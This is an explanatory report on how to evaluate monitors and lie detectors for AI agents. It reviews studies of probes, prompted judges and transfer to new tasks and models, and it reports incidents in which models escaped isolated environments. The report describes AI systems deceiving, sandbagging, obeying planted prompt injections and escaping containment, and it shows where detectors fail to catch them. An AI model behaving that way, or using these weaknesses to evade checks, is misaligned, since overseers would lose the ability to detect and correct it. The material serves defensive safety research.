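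A **random scorer** gives each run a random number. Its AUROC averages 0.5, but its results on many other measures depend on how common bad runs are. In the main AgentDojo test set, 85% of runs are successful attacks, so about 85% of a random scorer's alerts are correct. Scoring the same data with many random scorers also shows roughly how much a result can vary by chance.

### Counting clusters and comparisons

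A test set of several thousand runs may provide far less evidence than the same number of independent runs. The main AgentDojo test set has 2,686 runs but only 117 user tasks, or about 23 runs per task. If a monitor misreads a task, it will probably get most of that task's runs wrong. If results from runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.2, an average over all 2,686 runs would be about as precise as an average over 500 independent runs. Its margin of error would be 2.3 times as wide as one calculated by treating all the runs as independent.

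The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters. The company draws at random 117 times from its 117 tasks, allowing repeats, and takes every run of each task it draws. It computes the AUROC, then repeats the process. Abbasi and colleagues did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two monitors, the company scores both on the same draw each time and records the difference, so that an unusually easy draw doesn't favour either one.

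For payroll, the clusters might be the different payroll requests. The resulting interval applies to new requests of that kind, but it doesn't measure how much the score would vary across other new tasks, because the experiment includes only one. An interval that contains zero also doesn't prove that a change did no harm. When Abbasi and colleagues held out tasks in AgentDrift, the detector that reads tool sequences lost 0.020 AUROC, with an interval from a loss of 0.054 to a gain of 0.008, so a loss of 0.05 is still possible.

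Testing many cells raises the chance of a false finding. If none of the changes had any effect and the company tested each of the 18 cells at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 60% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests were independent. It can run fewer tests by comparing the seven groups in the table, and then apply the Holm correction, which Abbasi and colleagues also use. A p-value is the chance of a drop at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04. The company compares the smallest with 0.05/7 (0.0071), the next with 0.05/6 (0.0083) and the third with 0.05/5 (0.01). The first two pass and the third fails, so the company stops there and reports two effects, where uncorrected tests would have given four. It has to choose the seven groups in advance, because dropping the less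 interesting ones afterwards makes the correction too lenient.

### Contamination that the split doesn't show

A target can influence a monitor even if it is absent from the training data. A prompted monitor has no training set of its own, but its developers have usually tried several versions of the prompt, and the data they used to compare them affects which version they keep. Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that Meta may have refined the prompt with that benchmark in mind. The 0.930 result may therefore be too high. Developers can guard against this by recording every dataset anyone looked at while writing the prompt and treating all of them as source data.

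The monitor model can also be related to the model that wrote the test data. A Llama 3.3 70B model wrote the AgentDrift runs, so AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B might find them easier to judge. To test this, Abbasi and colleagues also ran the prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, Llama scored 0.856 and Claude 0.817. On AgentDojo, which Llama didn't write, they scored 0.930 and 0.934. Llama's advantage was 0.043 larger on the data from its own family. Comparing the two benchmarks removes any advantage that one model has on both, but Llama might do better on AgentDrift for some other reason, so this result is only suggestive.

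Replaying a past incident makes this problem harder, because the designers know what happened. The clearest example is the replay of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. It is a useful regression test, which checks that a known failure would be noticed if it happened again, but a weak test of transfer, because OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring after the incident. Diario TI reports that OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself and that no independent validation has been published.

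The same article adds that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during the July evaluations. The original failure was therefore at least partly one of coverage, and it doesn't show whether the monitors OpenAI had at the time would have flagged the attack. Running the pre-July version, unchanged, on the July logs would be a better test of that, since nobody could have designed it around the incident. Either replay would also need to include ordinary runs from similar evaluations, because a monitor that flags everything would catch the incident too.

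The September case, in which a model in training reached the live internet, is closer to a real transfer test because it happened after the redesign. According to Business Today, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. But it is a single case, and like the July incident, it began with a model getting out of an isolated environment. A monitor designed around the July incident might catch a similar escape and still miss an agent that misreports its results.

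OpenAI often turns a failure it has found into a fixed set of test tasks and tracks the results across generations of models, which is a good way to notice when an old problem returns. But if developers adjust a monitor after seeing its score on such a set, the set becomes part of building the monitor, and the next score on it is no longer a transfer result, even if the set was a clean target at first. The payments company could avoid this by leaving one task, perhaps tax filings, out of the 24 cells and not scoring the monitor on that task until the company has finished changing it.

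## Testing on new tasks and new kinds of misbehaviour

A held-out task can differ a little or a lot from the tasks in the training data. The payments company could reword the planted instruction and leave the rest of the invoice job unchanged. It could test the monitor on payroll tasks, where the agent uses other tools and records but the misbehaviour is still obeying a planted instruction. Or it could test for a kind of misbehaviour absent from the monitor's training examples, such as an agent claiming to have checked an invoice it never opened.

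Each of these changes removes more of the cues the monitor could have learned. Rewording removes the familiar phrases, but the agent still pays an account that appears only in an email. Moving to payroll also removes the suppliers, but the agent still acts on an outside instruction. A false report needs neither a planted instruction nor an odd payment, so the monitor can catch it only if the two kinds of misbehaviour leave some trace in common, which they may not. A monitor that fails on rewordings probably needs more varied examples, while one that fails on false reports may have had nothing general to learn.

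Much of the evidence comes from lie detectors, because researchers can get one model to lie in many different ways. A lie here is a statement that a model makes but believes to be false.

### New wordings

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions, half the time under a prompt to lie and half the time under a prompt to be honest. On new questions from the same set, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in one of eight styles, including pirate, formal academic and sarcastic. The mean AUROC fell to 0.76 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49 on the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had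 learned.

Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix this. On the other four styles, the new probes averaged 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest. But most of the rise from 0.49 to 0.98 can't be due to the extra styles, because the second experiment read a different layer of the largest model, where a probe trained without them already averaged 0.921. At that layer, the extra styles cut the share of misranked pairs from 7.9% to 1.7%, a useful but much smaller gain.

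A bigger worry is that in 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these answers from honest ones just as well as they separated the real lies, so they seem to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it. Such a probe might help a company detect that someone has told its agent to deceive customers, but there is little reason to expect it to detect an agent that starts lying on its own.

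### New domains

Kumar also tried the probes on other forms of deception. One dataset has the model play characters who deceive. Another comes from MASK, a benchmark in which the model, under pressure, contradicts a belief it otherwise holds. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. When tested on a different dataset, the probes averaged 0.52 across the 24 combinations of model, training set and test set.

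Some of the scores were far below 0.5. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on MASK, so it ranked the honest answer above the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs. Reversing its scores would make it a decent detector on MASK, but a developer would need labelled examples from it to know that. Kumar's follow-up analysis gives higher averages for the two largest models (0.71 and 0.60, compared with 0.58 and 0.42 in the full results), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Choosing the layer that worked best for the target didn't help.

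Scores like these don't show whether the activations contain the needed information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) checked this with a within-target control. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then trained probes on the target datasets themselves, using only 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the needed information, but the role-play probe was relying on the wrong part of it.

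Yoo and Skapars found that a probe using only 8 to 15 components came close to the within-target controls, scoring 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled target examples, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play data. These scores are upper bounds because the search used the target's labels.

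To choose components without those labels, they showed a language model the role-play examples at the two ends of each component and had it describe the contrast and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The study covers only one watched model and one source dataset, so the method may not work as well elsewhere. But its results fit the two rules in the payments example: several directions separate the classes in the source data, and a probe can't learn from that data which of them will still work on the target.

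### New kinds of lie

Developers often train lie detectors on text that the monitored model didn't write. The model then only reads the lie, so its internal state may lack the signals that accompany deciding to lie, and the detector could learn the style of the examples instead. If using such text were the main reason detectors transfer poorly, training them on the model's own lies should help.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of Anthropic and two research training programmes. They built 12 settings that tempt a model to lie. In one, the model plays a public-relations officer whose manager wants a damaging fact left out. In another, it solves chess problems after reading that its developers will delete it if its rating passes 1,200. In a third, a star marks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.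 The model picks that answer, then gives a plausible reason without mentioning the star. Other settings test whether the model will drop a belief to agree with the user.

To label the examples, the researchers asked a question neutrally to record what the model believed, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. They also checked whether the model kept its answer when challenged. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

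In one experiment, Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using half the lie types for training and the rest for testing. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap between the two groups of lie types. Combining more datasets didn't help either.

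So training on a model's own lies isn't enough to make a detector transfer. It may still be better than training on lies from another source. Hopkins and colleagues didn't compare detectors that differed only in who wrote the lies, so their results don't rule this out.

Detectors transferred better between types of lie that looked alike. A detector trained to spot a model denying it could make ASCII drawings also did well at spotting deliberately bad chess, where the model also hides an ability. Detectors for one form of sycophancy worked fairly well on others. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging. A company would want to know which types a detector scores poorly on, but the average of 0.70 to 0.75 hides this. For example, scores of 0.95 on three types and 0.50 on three others would average 0.725.

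Some low scores aren't failures of transfer. Detectors missed some unfaithful explanations and some sycophancy even after training on those very types.

Larger models with no special training often did better than the fine-tuned detectors. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 before fine-tuning. Each model was identifying its own lies, so Qwen3-235B may have scored higher partly because its lies were easier to spot. Models also did better when the prompt asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?"

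Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. One is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it follows the star and then invents a reason, the part of the computation that writes the explanation may lack the information that the star affected the answer. If so, training the model to confess can't supply that information. This would hurt a detector that relies on self-report, but not a separate monitor that reads the transcript, where the star is visible.

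Another possibility is that some of the responses labelled as lies weren't meant to mislead. A model that has low confidence in its answer may switch to the user's view because of how the question is phrased. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in one sycophancy setting, which suggests that lies are hard to distinguish from such switches there.

The third explanation is that the prompt changes what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may believe the company's version of events while it plays the part. Its answers in the two contexts would then conflict without either being a lie, and a detector trained on those answers would learn to spot the change of context.

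The last two explanations mean that some labels are wrong, but random errors can't account for the results. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect lie detector would score only 0.75 on both new and familiar lie types. Hopkins and colleagues saw about 0.75 on new types but 0.95 on familiar ones. Systematic errors could produce this pattern, for example if most cases of agreeing with the user were labelled as lies. A detector could then score well on familiar types by learning to spot agreement, which wouldn't help it find sandbagging.

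### Lies that come from training

Most of these lies came from a prompt. Developers worry more about a model that learned to hide something during training and whose prompt gives no hint of it. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that two leading kinds of detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of good cases left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

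These results are hard to interpret if the trained models weren't lying. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might have learned only to say the words. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Kretschmar and colleagues had checked beliefs in their own models. One model that was supposed to believe its user was male assumed so in 49% of new situations where gender mattered.

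Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One believes its user is a woman. It picks the feminine verb ending when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. If the user asks directly whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and then does so.

They trained three detectors on prompted lies, separately for each model, and tested them on the lies these models had learned. The "Apollo" probe reads the activations for the model's answer. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied. The third detector measures how strongly the model leans towards each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

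| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary text, no longer separated them.

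The new test differs from the old one in both what the models lie about and how they came to lie. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the gender secret in a system prompt, with no extra training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so the new subject alone was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the trained version came from the training.

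GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the models' reasoning and answers, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well it detects such lies, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the runs in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief would be harder to catch.

### Seeing an attack and acting on it

A similar confusion affects monitors for agents, because an agent can be exposed to an attack without obeying it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) measures exposure separately from commitment, defined as the agent going on to make an unsafe tool call.

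The main experiment uses 280 runs of a small Qwen model on AgentDojo's office tasks. The agent saw no attack in 40 runs, saw and ignored one in 99, and obeyed one in 141. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, labelling the 141 unsafe runs bad and the rest good. The probe flagged all 141 before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 clean runs. Its AUROC was 1.000 for telling runs with an attack from clean ones, but only 0.672 for telling which runs with an attack would end in an unsafe call.

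A single pooled AUROC can hide this because it depends on how many clean runs are in the test. Suppose a monitor detects exposure perfectly but, among exposed runs, predicts commitment no better than chance. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.64 on Sinha's mix of runs and 0.90 with ten times as many clean runs, even though it would be no better at predicting what the agent will do.

Sinha then retrained the monitors only on attacked runs, so that exposure could no longer help them, and let them read only the steps before the unsafe call. The next table shows how well they predicted commitment on the original tasks, under four other attack templates, and on a new set of travel tasks.

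| Monitor | Original tasks | New attack templates | Travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid probe, which compares activations with each class's average | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe, which learns a weight for each activation | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the visible text | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| The watched model, asked to predict its own behaviour | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.641 |

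On the original tasks, the logistic probe was clearly better than the centroid probe, so a company would have picked it. On both new sets it did much worse. The centroid probe's scores of 0.756 and 0.837 are encouraging, but they rest on only 33 and 15 unsafe runs, and Sinha chose it as the main monitor after seeing these results. The word-frequency classifier also scored higher than the centroid probe on the new templates. The evidence doesn't yet show that reading activations predicts commitment better than reading the text.

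The distinction may explain some conflicting findings. Sinha reports that *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) describes a probe that scored 1.000 on the contrast used to build it but raised no alert in any of 143 contexts that came just before an unsafe action. Sinha got a similar pattern from ordinary training and a better result from training on attacked runs, so the choice of training examples is a plausible cause, though Sinha didn't rerun the other team's data.

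Sinha also defines commitment narrowly, counting a run as unsafe only if the agent calls a tool that the attack needs and the user's task doesn't. These labels would miss a diverted payment, which uses the same tool as a legitimate one, so the payments company would need its own labels.

### Where transfer has worked

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes did badly when the request sat inside a very long prompt. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The simplest version of their design has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights, and takes the highest-scoring token for each:

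score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, and vₕ contains the weights for head h. As in Cunningham and colleagues' running-average probe, taking the maximum keeps harmless text from diluting the signal. Harmless text can still raise the score by chance, so testing on long harmless prompts matters as much as testing on long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues found that the new probe designs handled long inputs, but that broad transfer also required varied training data. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the work informed the monitoring that Google now runs on Gemini. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

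Prompted monitors can also transfer well, depending on what they have to judge. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for three families of models. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the organisers' baseline judge averaged 0.96 on one test set but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other, depending on the model family. EleutherAI's own method, which had the judge answer the question itself, list the claims in the tested model's reply and check them, averaged 0.93 over both sets. But teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and see its score, so by the end neither set was a fair test of performance on new data.

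EleutherAI also found that a judge can distinguish lies from honest replies without seeing any sign of deception. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and paired each with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie in the first group and honest in the second. Three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76, probably by using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This works for trivia, but a judge couldn't use it to check whether an agent had really opened an invoice. EleutherAI's linear probes had no such knowledge. Each did very well on some datasets and fell below chance on at least one other.

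In the more successful cases, the monitor had to detect the same thing in different surroundings, such as a request for help with a cyberattack inside a long document, or a false claim about geography written in another style. StepShield's prompted monitor did almost as well when its instructions omitted one category of violation, and it could still compare the agent's actions with the user's request. The worst failures came when the new examples shared only a label, such as "deceptive", with the old ones.

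This may also be why varied training data helped in some studies and not in others. Kumar varied the writing style in training and tested on other styles, so the probe learned to ignore style, which was what changed in the test. Hopkins and colleagues trained on several kinds of lie and tested on others. If those kinds have little in common beyond the name, adding more of them gives a detector more patterns to memorise but no general rule. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their monitors and labels.

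It makes sense for the payments company to vary the wording of attacks, the length of emails and the kinds of document in training, and to keep some of each for testing. False reports need a separate test and possibly a separate monitor. If the existing monitor scores 0.93 on reworded attacks, 0.90 on payroll and 0.55 on false reports, the company could still use it to catch planted instructions. For false reports, it might do better to check the log to see whether the agent opened the invoice.

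## Testing on new models

When a company upgrades its AI system, two models can change. One is the watched model, such as the agent that pays the invoices, which might move to a new release. The other is the monitor model, which reads the agent's logs and which the company might replace with a cheaper one. The tests for these two changes are easy to confuse, since a claim that a monitor "works across models" could refer to either.

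If only the monitor model changes, the company can give existing logs to both the old and new monitors and compare their scores run by run. If the watched model changes, the company needs new runs, because the new model may call different tools, write different reasoning and misbehave in different ways. When a model assesses its own conversations, as in Anthropic's self-assessment method, an upgrade changes both the monitor and the watched model. To separate the two effects, the company can have the new model assess the old model's transcripts. If it does well on those but badly on its own, the cause is more likely to be the change in behaviour than the change in monitor.

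### Monitors that read text or logs

A monitor that reads text can run on a new model's output, but how well it works depends on how much of what it learned was specific to the old models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, collected 31,264 runs of agents built on six models, on tasks from a public test of tool use. They looked for faults in how the agent worked, even when the task succeeded, such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside system before resolving an ambiguity. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to flag runs with these faults, then repeated the training without runs from gpt-oss-20B, the only OpenAI model of the six. On 455 test runs from gpt-oss-20B, the detector trained without that model's runs had an F1 of 0.767, compared with 0.793 when training included them. GPT-5.4, prompted without training, scored 0.483.

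The detector flagged 16.0% of the test runs, which works out to 56 of the 73 labelled faults and 17 false alerts. Replacing two of the false alerts with correct ones would have closed the gap, so leaving the model out of training made little measurable difference. F1 varied far more among models that were all in the training data, from 0.633 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.810 for one of the Qwen models. Holding out a different model might have lowered F1 more.

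The labels are a bigger concern, because they came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 300 runs, but the reviewers considered 275 of those runs normal, so calling every run normal would have agreed with them on 91.7%. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro tends to mistake certain phrases for faults, it probably does so for all six watched models. A detector that learned the same mistakes would score well on a held-out model without being better at finding real faults. Liu and colleagues also used the test runs to choose the training schedule, so gpt-oss-20B wasn't fully held out.

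Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, tested a monitor that reads only the task and the watched model's written reasoning. It is a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, and its prompt describes the behaviour to look for. They kept its threshold fixed and gave it reasoning from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which had produced any training data. Their score is

100 × recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

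so a monitor that flags everything scores 0 and one that tosses a coin scores 25.

| Behaviour | Standard test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a particular skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Following an instruction | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

The monitor also scored 62.9 and 64.1 on the two new models for recognising how they reasoned about maths and science questions. The columns use different examples, so small differences between them mean little. The monitor was already weak on instruction following in the standard test, and it did about as badly on Kimi. It did worse than a coin toss on GLM, although the reasoning contained some usable evidence, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.8 on the same text with only a prompt. A score of about 15 could come from 17% recall with 10% false positives, or 90% recall with 83% false positives. Without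 an AUROC, it isn't clear whether a new threshold would fix the problem.

The new-model test covered only four of the monitor's 11 kinds of behaviour. It left out deception, sabotage and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), so the good results on skill use and sycophancy give little evidence of how well the monitor handles the cases that worry safety teams most.

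Simpler text monitors can depend heavily on the family of models they were trained on. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier to detect harmful answers from one model and tested it on others. A classifier trained on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.95 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, but only 0.52 on Gemma. One trained on distilgpt2, a weaker model with less safety training, scored 0.82 on Gemma. The models were small and the labels came from simple rules, so the classifier may partly have learned the words those rules matched. Even so, the results show that a monitor won't necessarily work on new models just because it reads text.

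### Why a probe belongs to one model

A linear probe has an additional problem. Before any squeezing into the range from 0 to 1, its score is

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Each weight applies to one position in the activation vector h. If the old model's vector has 4,096 numbers and the new one's has 5,120, the probe has no weights for the other 1,024. Even if the company trimmed the longer vector to fit, the sum would probably be meaningless, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position for the same thing.

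Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the probe had weights (2, 0) and b = −1. In the old model, a planted instruction produces the activation (1, 0) and a harmless email (0, 1), so the probe scores them 1 and −1. The new model swaps the two positions, so the planted instruction scores −1 and the harmless email 1. The probe now ranks them wrongly, even though the new model's activations separate them just as clearly. Real models don't differ by such a neat swap. The old weights usually point in a direction unrelated to the one that separates planted instructions from harmless emails in the new model, and the AUROC ends up near 0.5.

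In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes fail on new models only because the models' activation vectors differ in length. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, whose activation vectors have the same length. They trained three kinds of probe to detect hallucinations, which are wrong answers that a model presents as correct. All three kinds did well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

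An old probe may still work on a fine-tuned copy of a model, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and most vector positions are likely to keep roughly the same meaning. However, Duan found that fine-tuning often degrades the probe. When the developer trains a successor from scratch, there is no such reason to expect the positions to keep their meanings, even if the new model has a similar name and a vector of the same length.

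### Ways to move a probe

The simplest remedy is to **retrain on the same labelled text**. The company runs its labelled transcripts through the new model, records the activations and fits a new w and b. This takes little computation and no new labels. It works best when the label describes the text, such as whether an email contains a planted instruction. If the label describes what the watched model did or believed, old transcripts work less well, because the new model is only reading another model's lie. Retraining doesn't guarantee a good probe. Fomin's probes, trained on the same text, caught nearly all the InjecAgent attacks on one watched model and none on another. The retrained probe therefore needs testing on runs by the new model.

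The company could instead **learn a map between the models**. It runs the same unlabelled texts through both and looks for a matrix M and a vector c that make M h_new + c as close as possible to h_old. The old probe can then score the new model:

s = w · (M h_new + c) + b

Fitting the map requires no labels, but even a map that fits well on average could reproduce the broad topic of a text and lose the small part of the activation that the probe relies on. *Relative Representations* reports some success with a related approach. If the company has labelled text, it should also retrain a probe directly, which is often just as easy, and compare it with the mapped probe.

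A more ambitious remedy is to **use features that don't depend on coordinates**. Suppose the new model's activations were a rotated version of the old model's, so that h_new = R h_old for some rotation R. Every number in the vector could change, but the distance between the activations of two tokens would not:

‖R h₁ − R h₂‖ = ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Deng and colleagues first tried a simple version of this idea, averaging token activations with weights based on the distances between them. Across five pairs of models, this raised the AUROC of transferred detectors from 0.47–0.52 to 0.62–0.67. Their full detector, CHORD, learns which relations between layers, tokens and parts of the activation vector matter. Each training step also sets aside one of the source models and favours changes that improve detection on it. CHORD still takes the activations as an input, so it still depends partly on coordinates.

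CHORD was trained on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested on the third, with each family left out in turn. Over eight models and seven sets of tasks, it averaged 0.804. The best method that needs no training averaged 0.715, and four ordinary trained detectors averaged between 0.50 and 0.52. CHORD depends heavily on both of its main ideas, as its average fell to 0.708 without the component that learns relations and to 0.727 without the step that sets a source model aside.

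Deng and colleagues also kept the model fixed and held out one set of tasks at a time. CHORD scored 0.780, and the ordinary detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68, so the ordinary detectors had learned something that carried over to new tasks but not to new models. The comparison between new tasks and new models is rough because the two experiments used different training data. Deng and colleagues didn't test the detectors on a new model and new tasks at the same time.

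Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, tested their detector, GURI, on models it wasn't trained on. GURI doesn't use activations. At each step of an answer, it reads the ten most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and it represents each token's text by a fixed code that is the same for every monitored model. It can therefore distinguish a model that splits its probability between "1912" and "1915" from one that splits it between "about" and "around". They trained a separate version on each of the nine combinations of three models and three question-answering datasets, and tested each version on all nine. These are the AUROCs for one dataset, HotpotQA.

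| Trained on | Tested on Gemma | Tested on Llama | Tested on Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.750 |
| Llama | 0.749 | 0.873 | 0.689 |
| Ministral | 0.740 | 0.497 | 0.788 |
| Plain confidence, no training | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.650 |

The detector's score fell by 0.108 relative to the within-target controls when it was moved from Ministral to Gemma. Moving it from Ministral to Llama lowered the score by 0.376, leaving it no better than chance, but the reverse move lowered it by only 0.099. Goldshtein and colleagues ruled out missing token codes as the cause of the poor result on Llama and have no other explanation. A company that had tested only one pair of models could have concluded either that GURI transfers fairly well or that it fails to transfer, depending on the pair.

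Plain confidence is a simple summary, such as the average, of the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. When only the model changed, GURI beat plain confidence in 17 of 18 transfers across the three datasets. It lost that advantage when the dataset changed too. In transfers between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, GURI averaged 0.621 and plain confidence 0.623. In transfers into or out of the third dataset, the averages were 0.510 and 0.591.

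The baseline had a small advantage, because the researchers used labelled answers from each target to choose the best of six summaries. The third dataset, unlike the others, supplies a passage to read, so it changes the format as well as the questions. But the first pair of averages is roughly what we would expect from adding the separate effects of changing the model and the dataset. Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the controls average 0.822. Changing only the model lowers this by 0.124 and changing only the dataset lowers it by 0.089, so the expected score for changing both is 0.609. Neither drop looks severe alone, but together they made the trained detector no more useful than a simple average.

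CHORD and GURI both detect mistakes, and different models may show uncertainty in similar ways. Neither study shows whether signs of deliberate misbehaviour are as similar across models.

### Recalibrating on the new model

Some monitors fail on a new model because everything it does looks unusual. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that trains only on healthy runs. From facts about each step, such as which tool the agent called, how long it took and a numerical summary of the text, it predicts the next step and measures how wrong the prediction was. It then keeps a running total:

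S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the standardised error at step t and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. A series of slightly odd steps can raise an alert even when no single step would.

Dubey trained this monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and moved it, without adjustment, to Llama 3.1 8B. With the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting failures, the AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised an alert on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. This recalibration includes refitting the predictions to the new model's healthy runs, which takes less than two seconds of computing. Changing the threshold alone couldn't have raised the AUROC.

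A company that upgraded its agent and left the monitor unchanged would get the score of 0.527. It could reach 0.885 after collecting healthy runs from the new model and using them to recalibrate the monitor. The 0.885 is a within-target control, since data from the target model helped to build the monitor, and the transfer gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.358. A developer who reports only the recalibrated score should at least say what data the recalibration needed.

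Dubey's monitor needs only healthy runs, which the payments company could collect by having the new model redo old invoices before it goes live. If some of those runs contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed, the monitor will learn to treat it as normal. A monitor that also needs bad runs is harder to adjust in time, because there may be no genuine examples of the new model misbehaving. The company would have to stage some, and the monitor might learn shortcuts from them.

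One of Dubey's checks needed no recalibration when moved to Llama. It uses the tool results an agent received to recompute the total the agent reported, and confirms that the agent made every required call. It caught all 110 failed runs and flagged none of the 10 healthy ones, though 10 runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 25%. The payments company could write a similar rule that compares the account an agent pays with the supplier's record. These rules don't depend on a model's style, but they only catch failures that someone anticipated.

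### Changing the monitor model

When the monitor model changes, the agent may behave exactly as before. But developers will have written the monitor's prompt and the rules around it to suit the old model's strengths and weaknesses.

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with three adjustable parts. A trigger decides which of the agent's actions need checking, a monitor model judges them, and a feedback component tells the agent how to continue after a problem. Another language model tries small changes to each part, writes a guide to what helped, and uses it to improve the system over several rounds. The paper measures safe success, the share of cases in which the attack failed and the agent still finished the user's task.

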